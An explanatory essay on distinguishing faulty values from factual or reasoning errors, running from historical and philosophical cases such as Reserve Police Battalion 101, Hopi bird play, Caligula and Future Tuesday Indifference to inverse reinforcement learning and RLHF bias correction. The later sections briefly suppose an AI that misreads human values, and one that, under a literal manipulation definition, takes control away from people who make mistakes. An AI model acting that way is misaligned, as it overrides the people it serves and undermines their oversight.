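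In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning argued that conformity, deference to authority and concern for their careers led most of the men to kill. Anyone who refused left the horrible work to his comrades and risked looking like a coward. Men who refused usually said that they were too weak to do it, rather than that it was wrong. Browning noted that no defendant in the post-war trials had been able to document a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

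Daniel Goldhagen replied in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) that the men killed because they thought Jews deserved to die. In his view, German culture had long contained an "eliminationist" antisemitism that presented Jews as powerful and evil enemies. He pointed out that some of the men humiliated and beat their victims without orders and posed for photographs. Men who hated the job but felt unable to refuse would have had no reason to do these things.

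The historians also disagreed about which testimony to trust. Goldhagen disregarded statements in which the men excused themselves unless other evidence supported them. That is a sensible precaution with murderers, but Browning objected that it would remove most of the evidence of reluctance and so make Goldhagen's conclusion almost inevitable. Browning also pointed to a small group of men from Luxembourg in the battalion who had grown up outside Germany but seem to have behaved much like the others. The evidence about them is thin, but it casts some doubt on an explanation based on German culture.

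The two accounts are more complicated than Browning blaming the men's will and Goldhagen blaming their values. A man who thought the shooting was wrong but took part because his comrades were watching was weak-willed. If he had instead calmly decided that their good opinion was worth more than the lives of children, his values were at fault. Browning himself thought the men had come to see Jews as people to whom they owed nothing, and it is hard to imagine them shooting 1,500 of their neighbours in Hamburg just to avoid looking weak.

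Goldhagen's account, on the other hand, depends heavily on a false belief. If the men sincerely thought that Jews were conspiring to destroy Germany, they were wrong about the facts, and we can't tell what they would have done without that belief. But the belief is a poor explanation of the gratuitous cruelty, because even someone who believes a prisoner is dangerous gains no safety by making him crawl.

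### Violence that seems right to the person who commits it

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it usually feel that it is right or even obligatory. On their theory, people use violence to create, protect or repair relationships as they think those relationships ought to be. For example, a father beats his son because he thinks children should obey, a gang member avenges a friend, and a man kills his sister because he believes she has dishonoured the family.

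On this view, violent people often have a conscience, and a stronger will would make them more dangerous. Better information might not stop them either. A man who kills his sister for the family's honour may know exactly what she did and how the neighbours will react. Unless a moral opinion can itself be a factual mistake, his values must be at fault.

In 2017, Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham reported experimental evidence for part of this theory. Participants who thought of victims as less than human were more willing to accept harming them for a practical benefit, such as money, but no more willing to accept violence they considered morally justified. This makes sense if people who want to punish someone need to see that person as able to deserve blame and feel pain. If so, reminding them that the victim is human may not prevent the violence.

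The claim about most violence is harder to establish. Fiske and Rai draw much of their evidence from histories, ethnographies and the explanations violent people give, and people often invent moral reasons after acting out of anger or greed. Their examples also range from spanking to war, and no one has measured what proportion of all this violence is morally motivated. A moral motive can also depend on a false belief. A Rwandan who killed a neighbour to protect his family may have felt it was his duty, but he would not have felt this if he had known the neighbour was harmless.

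### The Hopi and the birds

In all these cases, something other than bad values could also explain what people did. The Hopi children's rough play with birds may be an exception, since Richard Brandt found no factual belief that would explain why the adults tolerated it. He was partly testing Duncker's idea that people who seem to disagree about an act often understand it differently.

The children tied captured birds to strings, and the birds seldom lived long. One man told Brandt, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody objects to this." Brandt expected his American readers to object. If he was right that the two groups had the same relevant beliefs about birds, they differed in how much they cared about animal suffering, and no fact he knew of would have made them agree.

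Michele Moody-Adams questioned this conclusion in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To rule out Duncker's explanation, Brandt would have had to establish that two cultures understood an act in the same way in every relevant respect, and she doubted that an outsider could do this. Attributing a moral view to a whole people from conversations with some of its members is also risky. Brandt himself complained that anthropologists seldom recorded the beliefs behind moral opinions in enough detail to settle such questions.

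Another possibility is that the Hopi knew birds could suffer but rarely thought about what that was like. Doctors make a similar distinction when they ask whether a patient who can recite the risks of an illness appreciates what those risks mean. *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which people who saw themselves as more similar to bugs killed fewer of them. If Hopi adults had imagined the bird's experience more vividly, they might have stopped the game. But we could say either that imagining it would have corrected their understanding or that it would have changed what they cared about.

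Brandt's comparison may also make his American readers look better than they were, since many of them hunted or fished for pleasure. More than half of the students Buckels and her colleagues tested chose to kill bugs or help kill them, although they could have cleaned a toilet instead.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias revived the case in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008) to argue against moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. Realists often expect people to agree about morality once they are well informed and thinking clearly. Doris and Plakias list several ways a realist might explain a disagreement away, such as ignorance of the facts, self-interest or irrationality. None obviously applies to the Hopi, whose adults gained nothing from the game. They recognised that one philosopher's fieldwork could not settle the matter, so they looked for further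 cases in more recent psychological research.

To explain the Hopi case as an error, someone would have to name a belief that the Hopi held and Brandt's readers did not, and show that the tolerance disappeared when the belief did. Brandt found no such belief, but he could not rule one out.

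## Whether full information and clear reasoning would bring values together

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires a person would keep after taking in every relevant fact. Because the question is hypothetical, it avoids having to find out what people actually believe. Other philosophers have used similar questions to define what is good for a person, or what a person has reason to do. In effect, they imagine the correction test with every error corrected at once, and they disagree about whether cruelty would remain.

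### What people would want if they knew everything

Hume held that a desire for something for its own sake can't be false. Brandt thought we could still criticise such a desire if it would fade once the person took in the facts. In the procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. For example, a woman who has loathed dogs since one bit her as a child might remind herself, whenever she meets a dog, how few of them bite. Nobody may praise her, reward her or help her relax while she does this, because the change has to come from the facts alone. On Brandt's account, her loathing is irrational if it would disappear and rational if it would survive.

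Brandt accepted that some desires might resist any amount of information because people learned them so early in life, and that these would count as rational. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that this makes the desires of a compulsive eater rational even if he knows exactly what he is doing to himself. Sennett suggests three classes instead of two. Desires that information would weaken are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not affect are neither. This seems a better description of a sadist whose pleasure in hurting people persists whatever he learns about his victims, since the facts neither undermine nor support it.

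In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different test, in which the fully informed self acts as an adviser. He asked what this self, thinking clearly about the person's actual situation, would want the person to want. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains why an adviser might be needed, using the example of an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The informed self would like to spend the day on a hard problem, but we learn little from that about what would be good for the labourer.

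As Shemmer points out, this works only if the adviser wishes the labourer well. An adviser who wanted leisure for himself and drudgery for the labourer would be a poor guide to the labourer's good. Railton can't stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to define what is good for someone.

The adviser also considers only the good of the person he advises, so a tyrant's adviser might recommend more efficient terror. Railton treated morality separately, asking what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. He accepted that someone could act wrongly without being irrational, so his theory allows for a tyrant who is well informed, reasons perfectly and has terrible values.

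In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we have reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. On his account, rational people try to make their desires fit together under general principles, and may drop some desires and acquire others in the process. He was encouraged that moral argument had helped to settle past disputes about slavery and women's rights. If Smith is right, a cruel person must be making some mistake. He accepted that if fully rational people would not agree, there would be no reasons of the kind he described.

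### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who would be a counterexample to Smith's view. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer as much as possible. His aims never conflict, he has no false beliefs and he always chooses effective means. Learning more about how his victims felt would only make him better at torturing them.

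The real Caligula is a less convincing example than Gibbard's version, who has no other aim that his cruelty could defeat. Officers of the real Caligula's own guard murdered him after less than four years of rule, so if he wanted to stay alive, his cruelty may have been a mistake by his own standards.

Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, accepts that the imaginary Caligula makes no mistake. But Greif (2025) notes in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* that her theory is meant to let people be wrong about what is true for them, as the real Caligula may have been. The theory also doesn't require the rest of us to tolerate torture, since our own values give us reason to stop it. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street suggests that moral reasons may differ from a person's reasons overall.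 If so, we could call Caligula's conduct immoral while admitting that he has no reason to change it.

Derek Parfit tried to show that some desires are mistaken even when they concern only the person who has them. He imagined a man with Future Tuesday Indifference, who cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday. He knows which day is which, and he knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday and will happen to him. In an interview, Parfit (1995) said that the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, because it will be much worse. He compared the man to people who postpone an ordeal although this will make it worse, and said that the delay will not make the pain any less painful, "or any less ours".

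Street defended the man by imagining him in more detail. Perhaps he starts caring about his pain when Tuesday begins. Then he is in conflict with himself, because he spends the rest of the week arranging agony that he will try to escape on Tuesday. This resembles the reversals that suggest weakness of will, so the case is a poor test of whether a settled preference can be mistaken. Or perhaps he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He may then be like a monk who calmly detaches himself from the pain of hot coals, and it is no longer obvious that he suffers much or has chosen badly.

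Richard Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that the detached man prefers to have pain when it won't bother him, which isn't the same as being indifferent to Tuesdays. Chappell suggested offering him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday while a machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. Choosing Tuesday would mean accepting much worse suffering because of the name of the day, which Chappell finds as irrational as ever.

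In Chappell's version, the man can't say that the pain won't really hurt. But when he chooses to suffer on Tuesday, he knows how much it will hurt and what day it will be, so Street could still say that he is very strange but not mistaken. To call him mistaken, we have to claim that the intensity of pain matters and the day of the week doesn't. Most of us would agree, but this claim isn't a further fact about Tuesdays that we could teach him.

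Parfit later built a general argument on this intuition. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, sets it out in two steps: we all have reasons now to avoid future agony, and theories that base reasons on desires can't explain this, so those theories are false. Sobel accepts the first step but thinks Parfit has not established the second. Someone in agony wants it to stop, and a theory based on desires might count that later desire as a reason to act now. This would help explain why the man who starts to care at midnight has a reason to act earlier, but it would help less with someone who would never care at all.

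Even if Parfit is right about our own agony, he needs a further argument to show that Caligula is mistaken. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays will feel that pain himself, but the pain Caligula causes is felt by his victims. Caligula could accept that he has reason to avoid his own agony while denying that theirs gives him any reason.

### When information changes the person

Someone could try to defend Smith by denying that the imaginary Caligula is possible. To fully understand what his victims feel, he might have to feel something like it himself, which he seems unlikely to enjoy. If so, his cruelty would depend on incomplete understanding.

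But suppose we made Caligula live through a week of his victims' pain and he became gentle. As with the Hopi, we could say either that he now understood their pain or that his values had changed. Vivid experience can also change people for the worse. A nurse who felt every patient's pain might become numb to it, and a surgeon who imagined each cut might lose the will to operate without having learned any reason not to.

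David Velleman made a related objection to Brandt in 1988. The same facts can be presented in many ways, in words or pictures or from different angles, and each may affect a person's desires differently. If so, there may be no single answer to what someone would want after vividly considering the facts. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning, and concludes that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

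The order of the information may matter too. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable". To compare two very different lives, an adviser has to know what each is like for the person living it. If the adviser lives them one after the other, memories of the first will affect the second. Ten years in a convent would feel different to someone who had just spent ten years as a film star than to a nun who had never wanted to leave. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would then have to remember both at the end and reconcile the opinions formed along the way. On a smaller scale, people who reconsidered their choices between gambles gave different answers depending on which argument the experimenters had shown them.

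Connie Rosati asked why anyone should listen to such an adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing her work, gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to know how much this hurts them. If the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic version of herself would want, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order it just because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, because a person who could might lack the stable character needed to prefer either.

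Norlin answers that Rosati never shows that such an adviser is impossible, and that a theory could instead require people to know only as much as they are capable of knowing. This would make the adviser more like the real person, but more cruelty would survive the test because a man incapable of empathy would have to learn less. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by treating people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the tactless woman already wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser, but Caligula has no such wish.

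Shemmer describes a case in which it is especially hard to tell learning from changing. Someone's fully informed self converts to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and then wants the actual person to convert too. Another self with the same information might have remained an unbeliever. Neither has made an error, so we can't tell from information alone which of them represents what the person really values.

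We may still be able to tell faulty values from faulty beliefs in the clearest cases. If Caligula became gentle regardless of the order in which he learned the facts and how we presented them, ignorance would be a good explanation of his former cruelty. If he became gentle after learning them in one order and crueller after another, we could hardly say that either order had merely corrected his ignorance.

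### Whether people would agree after long reflection

People might try to avoid this problem by choosing how they would like to reflect. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of them would value. A person has many possible idealised versions, with different knowledge, experiences and powers of thought. These versions may disagree, and the person's present attitudes may not settle which one to follow. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot forever aim to approximate an ideal self and have to create themselves, often in the present.

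In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would eventually understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They report that a surprising number of draft readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of doing so under the right conditions. This is nearly the opposite of Ngo's view that nobody could be trusted with absolute power.

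MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that much moral disagreement comes from differing beliefs about facts, or from errors of reasoning that people would recognise if someone pointed them out. They expect advanced AI to correct many of these factual and reasoning errors, but they give several reasons to doubt that moral agreement would follow.

People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to turn people into beings who feel constant bliss and have hardly any preferences, which the second could consider a disaster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will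 still be close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

They also doubt that past moral progress, which encouraged Smith, is good evidence of future agreement. We judge that progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Some agreement also came from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the American government and then a revelation announced by the church's president. And many reforms depended on victims who could protest, unlike chickens or any artificial minds designed never to complain.

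MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if there are objective moral truths, most people would probably find them strange. If believing a moral truth necessarily motivates people, they may avoid learning one that would require them to give up too much, like the participants who didn't press a free button to find out what a stranger would be paid. If belief doesn't necessarily motivate people, everyone could learn the truth and ignore it.

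They see even less reason to expect agreement if there are no objective moral truths. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds should have them. People would also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much to trust their intuitions when these conflict with a simple principle, and correcting their factual errors and contradictions wouldn't settle those choices.

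Many people may not want to reflect in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine buying your partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after countless years of thought, you would see no justification for favouring your partner over a stranger. Most people would probably still buy the present. Powerful people might ask AI advisers how to carry out their existing ideology, as politicians already do with human advisers, and never ask whether it is wrong.

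These are good reasons to expect lasting disagreement, but such disagreement isn't necessarily dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard, because they think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. Two utilitarians who disagree about the best kind of happiness could each regard the other's ideal future as a terrible waste, yet both would stop Caligula. People with different values could also trade. For example, people who want a comfortable human society could have the Milky Way while utilitarians took the other galaxies. Partly for this reason, MacAskill now estimates the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from less than 1%.

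### How much would be left

If Smith is right, no faulty values would remain once people were fully rational. On his view, an official who knows that forty people will die from her policy, and doesn't mind, has not finished reasoning. Parfit also expected agreement, predicting in *On What Matters* (2011) that under ideal conditions, with the facts known and distorting influences removed, people would have similar moral beliefs. Even then, faulty values would remain if the official could sincerely believe that the policy was wrong without caring enough to refuse.

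On Brandt's and Railton's theories, how many cruel desires would survive full information and clear reasoning depends on human psychology. That would have to be discovered by observing people, and nobody can carry out the full procedure. The theories also leave open how to classify a person whose desires would change if the procedure were done in one order but not in another. Depending on that choice, the same official could count as having either a faulty understanding or faulty values.

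Street's view allows a residual of any size, because coherent people can start from any values. That doesn't mean real people are often like the imaginary Caligula. An official who is indifferent to strangers may love her brother, want to be decent and feel ashamed when someone compares her to a murderer. Her indifference conflicts with these values, so reflection might lead her to give it up. But it might instead lead her to stop feeling ashamed, and Street's theory doesn't guarantee that she would resolve the conflict in her victims' favour.

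Parfit and Street could agree about everything the imaginary Caligula would do and still disagree about whether he was mistaken. Even if he is ignoring a reason, his cruelty stays in the residual, because a reasoning error here means a faulty step from a person's own beliefs and values to their choice, and he has made none. An adviser looking for false beliefs and invalid inferences would find none in him, whichever philosopher is right.

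## Inferring values and errors from behaviour

Gibbard could say exactly what his Caligula wanted because he had invented him. An adviser or an AI would have to infer a real ruler's values and errors from what he does. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives for good results. In the inverse problem, a researcher tries to infer from someone's actions what reward that person was pursuing.

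Inferring values from behaviour works well when people mostly succeed at what they are trying to do. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these estimates improved route quality by 16–24%. Most travellers know where they are going and roughly how to get there, so researchers can treat occasional wrong turns as random noise.

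### What unlimited data would leave open

Christiano described a version of the problem without the practical obstacles. An AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" and thought it was still far from solved.

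With such a table, the AI could predict the person perfectly. But if it did what the person would do, it would repeat all their mistakes. To do better, it has to know which entries in the table are mistakes, so Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair". Researchers normally choose whichever model predicts best, but this doesn't separate mistakes from considered choices, because both can be predicted equally accurately. Christiano also doubted that there was any tidy theory to find. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising might be something like reproductive success, which is not what we mean by a person's values.

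When only part of the table is available, good predictions can be even more misleading. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on the hundredth. A system built on the assumption that she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that includes her plan but gets a few details wrong may do worse. Anyone who chose the more accurate system would mistake an instrumental preference for one of her values.

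More data could correct that mistake, because she would presumably abandon the task if the goal disappeared. Rawat and Rust report a proof that someone who watches a person in two sufficiently different environments can work out the person's rewards, up to a constant. But the proof applies to people who pursue their rewards rationally apart from noise, so it doesn't help with someone whose errors are systematic.

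### The walker and the donut shop

Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's errors and values together. In their example, Alice is looking for lunch in a small grid of streets. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her behaviour is odd whichever she preferred, because she could have kept walking to the café or gone to an identical donut shop closer to where she started.

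One explanation is that Alice preferred the café but didn't foresee how tempting the donuts would be once she was near them. Beth, who has similar tastes, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop.

Evans and his colleagues wrote a program that considered many possible walkers. They differed in how much they valued each restaurant, what they believed about which ones were open, how steeply they discounted delayed rewards, whether they foresaw their own lapses and how randomly they acted. For each combination, the program calculated how likely such a person was to take the observed route. It then applied Bayes' rule:

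P(walker | route) ∝ P(route | walker) × P(walker)

The last term is the probability of that combination before anyone saw the route. Combinations that make the route likely therefore gain probability at the expense of the others. Alice's route is likely if she acts very randomly, or if she doesn't foresee temptation. In the second case, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she would not have set off for it. But she can't value it so much more that she would have walked past the shop.

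If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. Her walk could then be evidence either of foresight about temptation or of a false belief that the shop was open.

In another test, the program was given three trips by one person, two ending at a donut shop and one at the café. It estimated a 0.59 (± 0.05) probability that she preferred the café. A version that made no allowance for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts, and could explain the café visit only as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the starting assumptions, and it rose when the researchers gave random behaviour a lower initial probability.

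They also showed the three trips to 50 people, of whom 27 (54%) thought she preferred the café, a split that could easily be chance. Their other experiments are more informative. When 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and knew that the walker had accurate information, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Participants who had no such background and wrote their own explanations more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer donut shop, or a simple preference for one shop over the other. The program ranked the same three explanations highest.

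Agreement with human judges shows that the program relies on some of the assumptions people make about each other, but those assumptions could be wrong. Evans and his colleagues themselves wanted researchers to find a standard other than human judgement.

The program also can't detect a kind of error that its designers left out. Steinhardt and Evans tested this with a simulated woman who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, a program that assumed she was rational apart from noise was very confident that she didn't care about the task. A program that allowed for procrastination never became confident of this. They also give examples in which the missing error is a false belief or a lapse of memory. If someone walks to a café without knowing it has closed, a program that assumes he knew will infer that he wanted a walk. If someone keeps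 forgetting her passwords, a program that doesn't allow for forgetting will infer that she likes resetting them.

### Any values can fit any behaviour

Even a very long list of possible errors would leave out some strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what would happen if nobody ruled out any of them in advance. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of the person's irrationality. If R is the reward the person is pursuing, p is the planner and π is the policy, meaning what the person does in every situation, then

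p(R) = π

An observer who knows the policy π completely still has to infer both the planner p and the reward R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Their proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always output the given policy.

Suppose an official approves a harmless water treatment and refuses a deadly one. Let R be 1 for each choice that protects the town and −1 for each choice that harms it. At least three descriptions of her fit:

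| Planner | Reward | Why she approves the harmless treatment | Why she refuses the deadly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | R: she wants the town safe | It scores 1, and refusing scores −1 | Refusing scores 1, and approving scores −1 |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | −R: she wants the town harmed | It scores −1, and refusing scores 1 | Refusing scores −1, and approving scores 1 |
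| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0: she wants nothing | She just does | She just does |

The descriptions imply the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer will not show which is correct. The correction test will not either, because it relies on the assumption that people use better information to get more of what they want. If the true laboratory report made her withdraw her approval of a deadly treatment, we would normally say that she had cared about the town all along. But an official who wanted to poison the town, and always chose the action she expected to serve that aim worst, would also have withdrawn it.

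Almost nobody would take the anti-rational official seriously, but an AI with no reason to dismiss her could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the AI can't rule out any reward, then whatever it does, its results under some reward would fall short of the best possible by at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

They regard their result as an instance of Hume's principle that no one can deduce what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, since the official's values seem to be a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal them. An observer could know her values without agreeing that the town ought to be safe.

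### Why simpler explanations don't help

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. We might expect this rule to reject the anti-rational official as an explanation, because the idea sounds needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit a person must together generate the person's policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent planner is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. So is a perfectly rational planner combined with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. On that second explanation, nobody ever makes a mistake. If an official divides 200,000 by 5,000 and gets 4 instead of 40, it implies that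 the official wanted to get 4.

The anti-rational explanation is only two minus signs longer than the one it reverses, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is more complicated than these strange ones, because it would have to describe each bias precisely. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain how much stronger, and why. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was very short, though presumably they would need to know the explanation first. Even if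 the conjecture is false, the problem of the minus signs remains.

### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour needs assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that observation alone cannot justify, called normative assumptions. For example, we might assume that people usually do better by their own standards when they know more, or that someone who sincerely regrets a choice probably made a mistake. Either assumption would count against interpreting the official as anti-rational. The second would also let an observer treat a smoker's regret as a sign that smoking is not what she values most.

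Earlier attempts to separate errors from values all relied on assumptions like these. Gilboa assumed that people's second thoughts are better than their first, and the economists who studied soft drinks assumed that people who said they drank too much were right. Neither assumption is absurd, but a critic could reject either one, accept all the data, and reach a different conclusion about what people want.

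The same framework also defines manipulation. Dai had complained that nobody could specify how manipulating people differs from discussing things usefully with them. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides someone's values when it puts them in a situation where their behaviour serves those values badly. For example, an advertiser who tricks people into buying something shouldn't conclude that they like it.

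The definition helps only if we already know what the person values. It also has no natural baseline, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational would count as overriding their values too. Taken literally, it would give an AI a reason to take control away from anyone who makes mistakes.

### A bias that leaves no trace

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that even an observer who knows what someone wants and how they choose may still be unable to tell whether that person sees the world accurately.

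They study a person who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown success rates, such as a doctor choosing between drugs. The doctor recognises a success as a success with probability u, and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. These probabilities never change. The success rate that the doctor perceives is then

perceived rate = u × true rate + v × (1 − true rate)

If the doctor notices every recovery but mistakes half of the failures for recoveries, then u is 1 and v is 0.5. A drug that cures 40% of patients will seem to cure 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, or 70%. An unbiased doctor might work in another hospital where all the drugs' true cure rates match the rates the biased doctor perceives, so this drug really does cure 70% of patients there. If the two doctors start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way, any pattern of prescriptions is exactly as likely from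 one as from the other. Someone who sees only the prescriptions can do no better than guess which doctor is biased, however many they see. In simulations of up to 800 choices, several statistical methods were right about 50% of the time.

A bias like this can reverse a person's choices. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, a drug that cures 40% of patients seems to cure 60%, and one that cures 60% seems to cure 50%. The doctor will come to prefer the worse drug, and an observer may wrongly conclude that this drug is better, or that the doctor cares about something other than curing people.

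The theorem depends on the observer not seeing the results. An assistant that could read the patients' records might notice that the doctor's favourite drug was failing. But nobody keeps such records for most of the choices that matter to people, such as whom to marry or trust.

An observer may also be able to expose a bias by intervening. Biechy and colleagues model confirmation bias as a tendency to discount bad results more heavily the more confident a person already is. Suppose the observer forces repeated failures of an option the user trusts. An unbiased user will give up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias will go on seeing successes and keep choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two types of user almost completely. A gentler method, which interfered only when users chose the option freely, took 27 rounds.

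This is like the correction test, except that the observer supplies misleading evidence instead of the truth. Biechy and colleagues warn that even 16 failures would be far too disruptive in real life. They think fabricating outcomes should be prohibited, and that any tests should take place in low-stakes settings with people's consent.

Forced failures also can't expose every fixed bias. Suppose a doctor overlooks half of all recoveries but never imagines one, so u is 0.5 and v is 0. A drug that cures 80% of patients seems to this doctor to cure 40%. If an observer makes the drug fail, this doctor sees a failure, and so does an unbiased doctor whose drug really cures 40%, so the two continue to behave alike. Forced successes would presumably expose the biased doctor, who would miss half of them, but an observer would have to suspect this bias to think of trying them. When v is above zero,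 forced failures affect the two doctors differently, but Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how easily an observer could then tell them apart.

### What current methods assume

Most methods assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. A program that makes these assumptions will usually produce an answer even when the assumptions are false. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a standard method can find a reward that explains any behaviour in which every action has some chance of happening. If the person doesn't make decisions the way the method assumes, that reward may not be the one they are pursuing.

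Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong. Researchers can use these conditions to work out how much error they can tolerate, but they would still have to find out how much error people make.

Another approach is to assume that errors fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. If we know only that such a person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, we can learn which option is best for them but not how much they value the others. That may be enough to recommend a film, but not for an AI that has to decide how much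 of one thing people would give up for another. The assumption also fails for some errors, such as those of Biechy's biased doctor, who never improves.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) offers a way to separate goals from beliefs. Suppose a woman wants a robot to reach treasure, and she compares short clips of it moving around a grid. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers clips in which it goes left. An AI that assumed she understood how the grid worked would conclude that she valued the left edge for its own sake.

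Marklund and Van Roy avoid this by giving each clip a score with two parts:

score = rewards during the clip + expected value of what follows

Her mistake about the map affects only the second part. If two clips end in the same place, it is the same for both and cancels out, so her choice between them depends only on what she values. The method can also estimate both parts from clips that end in different places. In a simulation, two people shared a goal but disagreed about whether a robot could pass through walls. After about 15,000 comparisons from each, the method recovered nearly the same reward from both.

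This is close to Hume's distinction between ends and means. A chess player who likes to see the opponent's queen captured usually wants it only as a means of winning, and the method is supposed to discover this. But it assumes that people judge every clip with the same consistent expectations about the future, and that they choose the clip they prefer more often than not. Someone whose temptations regularly overpower her judgement violates the second assumption, and the method might then count those temptations among her goals.

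Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, deal with biased answers more directly. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two responses is better, then rewarding the model for producing the sort of response people prefer. The usual formula gives the probability that someone prefers response 1 to response 2 as

logistic(β × (r₁ − r₂))

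Here r₁ and r₂ are how much that person values each response, and the logistic function turns their difference into a probability. β measures how reliably people choose the better response. If β is close to zero, the choice is almost random, so the program should learn little from it. Researchers usually give every choice the same β. Horter and her colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowered β for choices that seemed biased.

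They tested this on questions like the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and often say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the main test, three-quarters of the training answers favoured the biased response. A model trained in the usual way gave the right answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% for one trained with the adjusted β and 42.4% for one with no such training.

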